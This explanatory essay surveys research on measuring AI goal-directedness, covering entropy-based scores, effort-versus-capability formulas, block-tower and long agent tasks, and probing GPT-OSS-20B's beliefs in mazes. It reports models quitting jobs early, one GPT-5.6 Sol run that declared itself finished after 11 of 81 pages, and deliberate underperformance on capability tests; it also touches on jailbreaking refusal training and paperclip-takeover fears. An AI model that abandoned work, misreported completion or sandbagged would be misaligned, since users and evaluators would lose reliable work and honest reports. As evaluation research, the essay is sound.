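In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask to what extent a system pursues a given goal. They build on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps with what they call maximum entropy goal-directedness.

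One first has to choose which decisions to explain and a utility function, which is a number for how good each outcome would be if the system had the goal in question. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Take every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst possible to the best.
2. For each of these levels, find the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is where the name comes from.)
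3. Out of all these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. The score is how much better this policy predicts the system's choices than a random guess does.

Making the policies as random as possible avoids building in any assumptions beyond the goal and the level of performance. Including every level of performance means that the system doesn't have to be perfect to have a goal. For a single decision, the score is

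score = average of [log₂(probability that the best policy gave to the choice) − log₂(probability that a random guess gave to it)]

and for several decisions one adds up the terms. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability p. The policies to compare it with are those that go to the cheese with probability q, for every q between 0 and 1. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and log₂(½) is −1, so the score is the highest value of

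p × log₂ q + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − q) + 1

The value is highest when q = p. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the highest value is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. For a mouse that goes to the cheese three times in four, it is 0.75 × (−0.415) + 0.25 × (−2) + 1, or about 0.19 bits. For a mouse that chooses at random, it is 0 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits | Score with a sign added |
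|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| Three times in four | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| One time in four | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Never | 1 | −1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. Their own example is a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. In bits that would be 0.28 out of 1.)

A mouse that is right three times in four scores only 0.19 because the score measures evidence that the mouse isn't choosing at random, and one choice can't provide much. Over a hundred such choices, the evidence comes to about 19 bits, or odds of nearly half a million to one.

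The mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as high as the one that always does. The levels of performance in step 1 include the worst possible, and the policy at that level, which never goes to the cheese, predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and think it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident, since a mouse that misses the cheese a hundred times in a row is not just unlucky. They add that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance, which gives the last column of the table.

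The measure avoids Shimi's problem with vague goals. If every outcome counts as reaching the goal, no policy does better than any other, and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with a simulated figure that had to cross a grid and avoid a cliff while the wind sometimes pushed it off course. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored a perfect policy for each target. The score fell as the target grew, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence that anyone was aiming at it.

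### The player who tries and loses

Suppose a goalkeeper has to dive left or right for each penalty, and the kicker's run-up shows where the ball will go. If she reads it correctly three times in four, she scores 0.19 bits for diving the correct way, the same as the mouse. A second goalkeeper tries just as hard but can't read run-ups, so she dives the correct way half the time and scores 0. A third doesn't care about the match and picks a side by tossing a coin, so she also scores 0. The measure doesn't distinguish the goalkeeper who can't read run-ups from the one who doesn't try here, and it would have to be adjusted for what each goalkeeper is capable of to do so.

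A fourth goalkeeper has learned to read the run-up backwards and dives the wrong way every time. She scores 1 bit, the same as a perfect goalkeeper. If we add the sign, she scores −1, the same as a goalkeeper who has taken a bribe to let every penalty in. Neither version of the score distinguishes a false belief from the opposite aim. To tell them apart, we would need an independent way to find out what she believes.

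In longer games, the dependence on results is easy to miss, because the definition compares choices and not outcomes. The policies in step 2 can be described with a single number, β, which is zero for random play, positive for play that tends towards the goal and negative for play that tends away from it. When one adds up the predictions over a whole game, the terms for individual moves cancel out. For a fixed starting point, the formulas of MacDermott and colleagues then imply that

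average log-probability of the system's moves = β × average utility − C(β)

where C(β) doesn't depend on how the system plays. So once the game and the utility function are fixed, the only thing about the system that affects its score is how well it does on average. Two players who win equally often get the same score, even if one plays thoughtfully and the other plays strangely.

If AlphaGo loses every game against AlphaZero, and a program that places stones at random also loses every game, both score zero on this measure for trying to win those games. An experienced Go player could tell the two apart within a few moves. AlphaGo's score would probably rise if the utility function counted points instead of wins, since it would presumably lose by less than the random program, or if the test included weaker opponents.

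Poor odds don't necessarily lower the score, however. Suppose a bold plan gives an underdog a 2% chance of winning a match and a cautious plan gives her 1%. If she always picks the bold plan, she scores a full bit, because she does as well as anyone in her position could. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, so chances of 2% and 1% give the same result as 100% and 50%. But if her choices can't affect whether she wins, she scores zero. The assistant that found the nine o'clock train full would also score zero on the goal of getting a seat that day, although its behaviour on days with free seats could show that goal very clearly.

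Random moves lower an agent's score even when its goal stays the same. In the grid with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues took a policy that headed for the target and replaced some of its moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score fell towards zero. One could say that the agent cared less and less about the target, or that it cared just as much but made more mistakes.

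MacDermott and colleagues treat their measure as an indication of how much evidence of goal-directedness the chosen decisions and outcomes provide. They say a low score needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness, since an observer may have chosen the wrong outcome to look at. When they don't know what a system's goal is, they search through many utility functions and take the highest score. For the bribed goalkeeper, the search would find that the goal of letting the ball in predicts her dives perfectly. It would find the same for the goalkeeper who reads the run-up backwards, even though she is trying to save the shot.

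## Measuring effort apart from capability

The goalkeeper who can't read run-ups and the one who tosses a coin both score 0 on maximum entropy goal-directedness, because it makes no allowance for what each of them is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make that allowance. They tested large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In everyday language this is close to effort. Their formula is

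goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is a score for how well a system does a task, averaged over many runs. The random return is the return the system would get by choosing its actions at random.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. One model could reach 18 cm if it made full use of its capabilities, but it builds 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or 0.67. A weaker model could reach only 16.5 cm, and it does. It scores 1 despite building a shorter tower, because it makes full use of its capabilities.

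A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's capability, since a model can't do better than it is capable of doing.

The formula separates the two goalkeepers. Suppose the coin-tosser could read three run-ups in four if she cared. She dives the correct way half the time, so she scores (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ (0.75 − 0.5), which is 0. The goalkeeper who can't read run-ups would dive the correct way only half the time even at her best, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. That seems fair, because her dives aren't evidence either way about her effort. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and suggest that adjusting for capability could deal with such cases. The formula gives the stone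 no score either.

Systems that can do only slightly better than chance are harder to score reliably. If a model's best is 15.2 cm, an average tower height of 15.1 cm scores 0.5 and one of 15.3 cm scores 1.5, and a few lucky towers could account for the difference.

### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model reads a text description, reasons with no limit on length, and gives one command at a time, such as to measure a block or stack it on another. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The instructions mention this error and set no limit on the number of measurements.

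Repeated measurements make comparisons more reliable. If two blocks are 8.6 and 8.0 cm tall, the shorter one will look taller about 30% of the time when each is measured once, and about 13% of the time when five readings of each are averaged.

There were four main tasks, and the researchers also tested the skills that each one requires in separate, smaller tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
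|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
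| Combined | Do all this without being given the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each command had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To estimate what a model would achieve at full use of its capability, the researchers simulated a builder with the same skills that the model had shown in the smaller tasks. For Information Gathering the simulation worked like this:

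1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when estimating a height was its only task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record how tall a tower they really make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.6 and 8.0 cm tall and the errors drawn are −0.2, −0.5 and +0.4 cm. The blocks then seem to be 8.8, 8.1 and 8.4 cm tall, so the simulated builder stacks the first and third, which seem tallest, and gets 17.0 cm instead of 17.6 cm. A model that makes large errors when it only has to measure therefore gets a lower ceiling. The simulations for the other tasks add steps, such as drawing the number of arrangements the model comes up with.

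### What the models left undone

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Their apparent shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were too small to rule out full use. Several models fully used their capabilities on Cognitive Effort, where they only had to think and answer.

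The shortfall was clearest in how often the models measured. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without them, and its towers were worse than they could have been. Measuring less would have been sensible if the models had still arranged the blocks as well as possible, but most didn't.

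A model's score can differ a lot from how well it performs. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it. They built about as accurately within the larger task as they did in the separate test of building. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect in the separate test but no better than the other models in the larger task, so they scored lower. Their results in the larger task alone would have given no reason to think they could do better.

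The models measured less carefully in a larger task, although some of them built just as well. The researchers wonder whether models become less impatient when a step comes at the end. There may be a simpler reason, since the simulation wouldn't let a model finish building while it still held a block, but nothing prompted a model to measure again.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But all four tasks involve the same blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that an evaluation would ideally use hundreds of tasks from dozens of fields.

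They also tried changing how hard a model works by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. In Information Gathering, it did better when urged and worse when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even when urged, it did far worse than it should have if it had fully used its capability.

A rival explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation and then had them build. The models generally did better this way than when they were given the larger task directly, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. So length is probably not the main cause. But the researchers had also organised the work for the models, so the check doesn't rule out poor planning as a cause.

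### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Psychologists sometimes measure persistence by giving people anagrams, some of them unsolvable, and seeing how long they keep trying. Everitt and colleagues devised a similar test for models. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but when the tower reaches a preset height, the wind knocks it down. The model can then stop or start again.

In one run, a version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, replied that building might not be feasible in such strong winds, and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, wrote that it was determined to finish, and stacked all 15 on the next attempt. Ranking the models by average tower height gave much the same order as ranking them by the main tasks, except among the Gemini models.

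One weakness of the test is that after the fall, the model is told that strong winds are making construction very difficult. GPT-4 gave this as its reason for stopping. If it believed, perhaps wrongly, that every tower would fall, stopping was reasonable and not clearly a lack of effort. Continuing isn't always a sign of effort either. When estimating heights, some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the command to measure, so the researchers compared median numbers of readings instead of averages.

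### Does a small task draw full effort?

The method assumes that models do their best in the smaller tasks. If a model makes less effort there too, the method underestimates its ceiling and gives it too high a score. Suppose the model that could reach 18 cm measures carelessly in the separate test, and the simulation therefore puts its ceiling at 17 cm. Its 17 cm tower then gets a score of 1.

This probably happened to some extent. Any model that can take an average could reduce its typical error in estimating a height from 10% to about 1% by averaging a hundred readings. But in the published examples of the height task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings and Gemini 1.5 Flash after three. Their errors therefore depend on when they stopped as well as how well they can measure. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in this task as another measure of goal-directedness,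 so they treat a model's behaviour in one task as evidence of both what it can do and how hard it tries.

This problem mostly biases the scores in one direction. If the smaller tasks don't draw full effort, a model's true ceiling is higher than the estimate, and its true score is lower than the reported one. A low score is therefore informative, since the model showed more skill elsewhere than it used in the larger task. A score near 1 could mean full effort, or equally little effort everywhere. (A model that underperformed on purpose in the smaller tasks would look weaker and more diligent than it is.)

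A low score could also mean that the model has each skill but doesn't see how to combine them. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring first and then comparing arrangements. But all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

Other evidence suggests that a model can work out what to do and still not do it. *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, describes a frontier model that scored zero on seven tasks. On four of them, it wrote a detailed plan that correctly identified which pages to visit and what to collect, but stopped after a few steps, sometimes without opening a page.

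The model may also have other goals. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times. Suppose a certain model gives avoiding one more reading the same weight as 0.1 cm of tower height. It will stop measuring when the expected gain from the next reading is less than 0.1 cm. It may then score 0.67, even though it is balancing a tall tower against a short conversation as well as it can. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare it to the way people and animals save energy. Their score measures only effort towards the goal in the instructions.

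Rajcic and Søgaard think this kind of difficulty is general, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that wants cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it still wants cheese if it would only go for it tomorrow. One could likewise describe the model as wanting a tall tower, or as wanting a fairly tall tower with little effort. The ambiguity matters less to someone who only needs to know whether the model will do a thorough job, because the score is useful whatever the reason for the shortfall.

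### What it would do if it tried

The ceiling in the formula is an estimate of what a model would achieve if it did its best. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability in a similar way. They say a model is "trying" to do something when its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing, though they use the word for convenience and don't assume that models are agents. On their account, a model is able to do something if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the request and the software around the model.

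This is a version of the old definition of ability as success if one tried. Developers train models to refuse requests for hate speech, but people can still get it by wording their requests cleverly. Harding and Sharadin say that the training makes the model try less often but does little to change what happens when it does try. They also say that showing a model a few solved examples helps get it to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at the task it is trying.

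Their account has the same problem as the old definition. If training worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech under any conditions, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, yet we would probably say that it had lost the ability. Lehrer's example of the person who can't choose a red sweet shows the same problem. The philosophers suggest a possible repair, requiring that the model could in practice take some action that would lead to the result.

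One proposed way to test whether a model is trying is to change the question. Suppose it answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to answer "57" to every question would get the sum right but fail this test. The researcher asks many such questions, discards the answers that don't count as attempts, and measures how often the rest are right. She then repeats this under other background conditions and looks for any in which the model succeeds reliably.

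Measuring effort with the formula of Everitt and colleagues risks circularity, because the formula requires us to know what a model can do, and we can't learn that without knowing when the model is trying.

The test with altered questions seems to detect whether a model is trying even when its answers are wrong, but it doesn't measure how hard the model is trying. A model whose answers are always one too high would pass, for example. Another model might measure each block once and stack the two that look tallest. With different blocks it would usually choose differently, and with the same blocks renamed it would usually choose the same ones, so it roughly passes. If its tower is poor, that counts as a failed attempt and therefore as evidence of limited capability. Harding and Sharadin could correctly reply that the model may succeed under conditions nobody has tried yet, but in practice this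 makes a model's measured capability the best result anyone has gotten from it so far.

The test also requires some competence. Suppose someone asks a model 100 sums, each in two wordings. It gives the same correct answer both times for 40 sums and two different answers for the other 60. The test discards the 60 as non-attempts, which leaves the model with a perfect record on the 40. But perhaps the model was trying to add every time and is erratic. Harding and Sharadin sensibly advise caution when a model passes on only a narrow range of questions, but this doesn't settle whether the model was adding erratically on the 60 or doing something else.

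A model can also fail the test while appearing to pursue its task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) examined five models in simulated settings such as a household. All five sometimes acted before they had a goal they could interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when there was an obvious next step, such as putting a book on a shelf after picking it up and walking there, compared with 28.9% when it faced an open choice. If the instructions ask for the book to go on the shelf, a model that puts it there succeeds, but it might have done the same whatever the instructions were.

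Completely independent measurements of effort and capability are probably impossible, because every test of capability records behaviour that took some effort. But researchers can narrow the possibilities with other kinds of evidence:

- Repeated attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of a model's reach if the model never succeeds in a large number of attempts. If it fails all of 128 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/128, or about 2.3%. This requires no smaller tasks, but 128 half-hearted attempts could give the same result.
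- Supplying the earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares how a model does on a step when it gets correct answers to the steps before it, false answers, or none. If a model stacks blocks well once it has the true heights, the trouble was in the measuring, though perhaps from lack of skill and perhaps from lack of effort.
- Looking inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests capabilities, because consistent failure may come from their limits, and then checks whether information about the goal can be read from the model's internal activity. Finding it there would be some evidence that a failing model had registered the goal, but wouldn't show how hard it was trying to reach it.
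- Prediction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) trains programs to predict whether a model will succeed, some using only the capabilities that a question demands and others also using the model's propensities, such as its aversion to risk. If the propensities improve the predictions, they carry information that the capability demands alone don't.

### Newer models on longer tasks

Everitt and colleagues scored models that are now far less capable than the best ones. They left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the simulation's replies. Later studies used much longer tasks and different measures, but also found models stopping with work left to do.

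*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 simulated office and factory jobs, such as booking freight or updating linked documents. A simple program had already completed every job, which showed that each was possible. Each model could use more commands than the program had needed. The shortest jobs involved up to about 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) of exchanges with the software, and the longest about a million.

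The models completed an average of 90.4% of the individual goals on the shortest jobs and 46.8% on the longest. They often stopped long before they had to. Among the longest jobs in which a model submitted a final answer and failed, 54% ended with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of the permitted commands unused, compared with 2.4% among the shortest. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to update 81 pages but declared itself finished after completing 11 and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted commands. When the system asked for confirmation, the model submitted its answer again.

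Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.3% of the goals in the shortest jobs but only 21.3% in the longest, while Grok 4.6 completed 73.4% in the longest. In one of the longest jobs, Grok made all 256 bookings with 3,571 commands, 170 of which produced errors.

The models rarely abandoned a goal after failing at it once. When a goal failed a check, they never had it checked again in 5.4% of cases in the shortest jobs and 10.1% in the longest. Returning to a failed goal is roughly comparable to rebuilding the fallen tower, and by this measure the newer models look fairly persistent. It seems they more often stopped with much of the job untouched.

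These results alone don't establish that the models could have done more, because a model that succeeds on short jobs may be unable to keep track of everything in a long one. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It made models continue after they had stopped, and they achieved more, although the gains shrank as the work went on. So a model can stop before it reaches the limit of what it can do.

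Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance jobs with different software around it. It completed 18% of them with the software used in the main tests and 84% with OpenAI's Codex. If we take 84% as its capability and assume that random commands would complete none, the formula gives it a score of 18 ÷ 84, or about 0.21, in the main tests. Some of the shortfall may have come from the software rather than from lack of effort. The two set-ups differed in how the model gave commands, how it reached the provider's servers and how it kept track of earlier work, and any of these differences could have made the jobs harder even for a model that was trying its best.

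## Judging a failed action by the system's own beliefs

Everitt and colleagues' formula accounts for what a system can do, but not for what it believes. We need to know where each goalkeeper thinks the ball is going to tell the one who reads every run-up backwards from the one who has taken a bribe. If the first goalkeeper dives to the side where she expects the ball, she is trying to save the shot, even though she dives the wrong way. The same goes for Davidson's traveller, who is mistaken about where his plane is going.

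People can often tell us what they believed. Researchers can question an AI model too, but they can also examine its internal activity while it acts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI language model that anyone can download and inspect.

### A walk through a maze

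The model had to move across a grid to a goal square. It received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose whether to move up, down, left or right at each step. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes without any loops. The model made ten attempts on each of 300 grids, and a search program worked out the best moves from every square.

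The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no wrong moves on open grids, but a third of its moves in the mazes were wrong. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

The model was always shown the correct grid, so any false belief had to come from misreading, as the assistant's did when it looked up Sunday's trains. The researchers had also tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model then kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, as did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. They dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether these failures came from a lack of skill or the lack of a goal.

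### Reading a map out of the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from these numbers. Arghal and colleagues used one as follows:

1. Give the model a grid and record its activations in a middle layer, just before it starts reasoning about its move.
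2. Train the probe on many such recordings. It receives the activations and the coordinates of one square, and learns to classify the square as wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position.
3. For a new grid, apply the probe to every square. The answers form a decoded map.
4. Take the likeliest square for the goal and the likeliest for the model's position, and work out the best moves on this map.
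5. Compare the model's actual move with the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map.

Suppose the goal is three squares to the right, but the decoded map puts it three squares up. If the model moves up, that is the correct move according to the map, even though it is the wrong move on the actual grid.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The share depended heavily on the number of walls, from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in the mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the model's failures came from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

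They also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the activations contain some information about where the model will go, but random guessing is an easy standard to beat because routes through a maze often run straight for several squares.

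### The useless key

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. About half of the possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square, so some of this would happen by chance. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

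Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might have believed that it needed the key, or it might have had a second aim of collecting keys. It might also have gone for the key out of habit, as Amaya's absent-minded diner goes to the salad bar. We can't tell which from the decoded maps, since the probe had no category for keys. Even a map that included the key wouldn't show why the model went for it.

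### How many wrong moves would fit by chance?

The 57.9% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of wrong moves would fit the map by chance, which Arghal and colleagues don't report.

If the decoded map were unrelated to the model's beliefs and put the goal in an arbitrary place, about half of all moves on an open grid would still be correct according to the map. This is because when the goal is up and to the right, for example, going up and going right are equally good first moves. In a maze, usually only one move is correct, so the share would be about a quarter. The reported share also falls as walls are added, as it would by chance.

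The decoded map resembles the true grid, however, so a move that is wrong on one will tend to be wrong on the other. This lowers the share of wrong moves that we should expect to look right on the decoded map by chance. But the probe was poor at detecting walls. If the model heads straight for the goal and into a dead end, its move will look right on a map that lacks the wall, whether or not the model missed the wall too. One could estimate the combined effect by adding similar errors to the true grid at random and counting how many of the model's wrong moves then became right.

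For the largest grids, the published averages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 moves:

| | Right on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the true grid | 657 | 130 |
| Wrong on the true grid | 128 | 85 |

A false belief might explain the 128 moves that were wrong on the grid but right on the map, though some of them probably matched the map by chance. Another 130 moves were right on the grid but wrong on the map. If the map showed what the model believed, the model must have made those 130 moves against its own beliefs. It is more likely that the map misrepresented its beliefs.

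Averaged over all grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were right on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If an agent acts on a false map, more of its moves should be right on that map than on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues answer that the probe marks several squares as the possible goal, so choosing a single square discards information. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate squares for the goal and for the model's position, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. But with more candidates, almost any move is right for some pair of squares, so this improvement also needs to be compared with chance.

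The probe classified only about 70% of squares correctly, and the model need not share its mistakes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues followed up with the same model in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). In 15 situations, they asked it directly whether each neighbouring square was blocked. It answered correctly every time, whereas the probes, reading its activations from before the reasoning, were right 85% of the time. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have checked more carefully when asked than when choosing a move, but it suggests that some of the false beliefs on the decoded maps are errors by the probe.

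### Does the model act on what the probe reads?

Even if a map can be decoded perfectly from the model's activations, the model might not use it to choose a move. To test this, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. If the model uses the copied information to choose its move, the move should change. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did, but that comes close to giving the model a different grid.

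Because the edits failed, nobody has shown that the decoded map is a cause of the moves. The model may still use the information, which may be spread over many layers. The researchers also read the map before the model reasoned, so the model could have corrected a misreading before it moved. Reading the map later would have been less reliable, because the probe's accuracy had dropped from about 75% to 60% by the end of the reasoning.

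Okcu and colleagues measured how far the model's moves departed from its decoded beliefs. Their "belief-action gap" is

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

where both values depend on the decoded beliefs and on an estimate of what the model prefers. Suppose the decoded beliefs give an 80% chance that the goal is to the right and a 20% chance that it is above, and that a step towards the goal is worth 1. Going right is worth 0.8 and going up is worth 0.2. If the model goes up, the gap is 0.6.

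Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. In the 2,465 decisions where the probes detected no false belief, a gap still remained, though reasoning reduced it from 0.514 to 0.288. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. These look like slips, similar to pressing "cancel" with the right train on the screen. The size of the gap is less certain, because the model's estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of its moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after.

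Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in three models that played games with hidden information, such as a version of poker. The models would have done better in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the beliefs that the probes decoded.

Whether these models had true beliefs and failed to act on them depends on what counts as a belief. Sobotka and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean the most accurate information that a simple probe can read, and they note that philosophers may use the word differently. On Dennett's view, for example, a system's beliefs are those that, together with its goals, best predict its behaviour. Information in the activations that never guides a move would then not be a belief. The model that walked into a wall might have carried the information that the way was blocked without believing it at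 that moment.

### What behaviour leaves open

Probes are hard to interpret, and we cannot always infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that this is true even if the system always does what it believes is best.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. Some patients now start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two pictures of how the disease works agree on everything that anyone has observed so far, but disagree about these patients:

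| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Patients so far, on both pictures | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first picture | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the second picture | 80% | 40% |

No one could tell which picture the system had by watching it treat more of the earlier patients. Suppose the first picture is true and the system has the second. It will choose treatment A and help 20% of the new patients when it could have helped 80%. Its doctors would think it used to choose well and now chooses badly, but its aim hasn't changed, and its choice would be right if the second picture were true.

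Bellot and colleagues show that observers can use past behaviour to rule out some choices if the new situation came up often enough in the past. But they can't rule out anything if the system learns only that something has changed and observers don't know how it changed, or if the system has adopted a goal of its own and nobody knows how that goal relates to the intended one. These results also assume that the system chooses the option it believes is best, or one nearly as good, whereas a failing agent may be making slips.

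Asking a system questions can reveal more about its beliefs than watching it act. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked various models for 16 judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They used some of a model's answers to estimate the probability it assigned to the disease, then predicted its other answers from that estimate alone. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. GPT-OSS-20B may therefore be a poor guide to how closely stronger models act on their beliefs.

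### Which limits looking inside removes

In principle, looking inside the system removes the difficulty that Bellot and colleagues describe. If a probe could read which picture of the disease the medical AI had, observers could predict its choice and understand why it failed. But the maze probe read only where things were in the maze. The medical case would require reading what the system expects to happen under conditions it has never encountered, which is much harder.

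A probe could also help with an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, in which two mice compete for the same cheese. When one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a bad nose. A probe that revealed where the first mouse thinks the cheese is would show which is true.

But decoding beliefs doesn't by itself reveal a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having 20° as its goal. The maze study avoids this problem by assuming a goal. It counts a move as right on the map if it leads towards the goal square, and doesn't compare this goal with others that might fit the same moves.

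Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not be fully represented inside the system. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, and a probe for "cheese" would then find nothing. They also argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to train a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The classifier did no better than chance. This suggests that a probe trained on one model may not work on another. The result counts less against the maze study, which trained and tested its probe on the activations of a single model. Within one model, the same information is more likely to take the same form from one grid to the next.

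## Whether consistent and scattered errors reveal an aim

Another approach is to give a system the same task many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. This requires only the system's results, whereas probes require access to a model's activations. If a traveller asks an assistant for the nine o'clock train on thirty Saturdays and it books the ten o'clock every time, he may suspect that it prefers the ten o'clock. If it books the ten o'clock once, then a bus, then a hotel room, it doesn't seem to be aiming at anything in particular.

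Sohl-Dickstein (2023) applied this contrast to fears about powerful AI. In a familiar story, an AI told to make paperclips overthrows governments and paves the Earth with paperclip factories. To do this, it must pursue one wrong goal very consistently. He described people as "a hot mess" who often go wrong by pursuing no consistent goal, and pointed out that an AI could do the same.

### Bias and variance

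Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this contrast into a measurement. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues.) They use a standard result from statistics:

average error = bias² + variance

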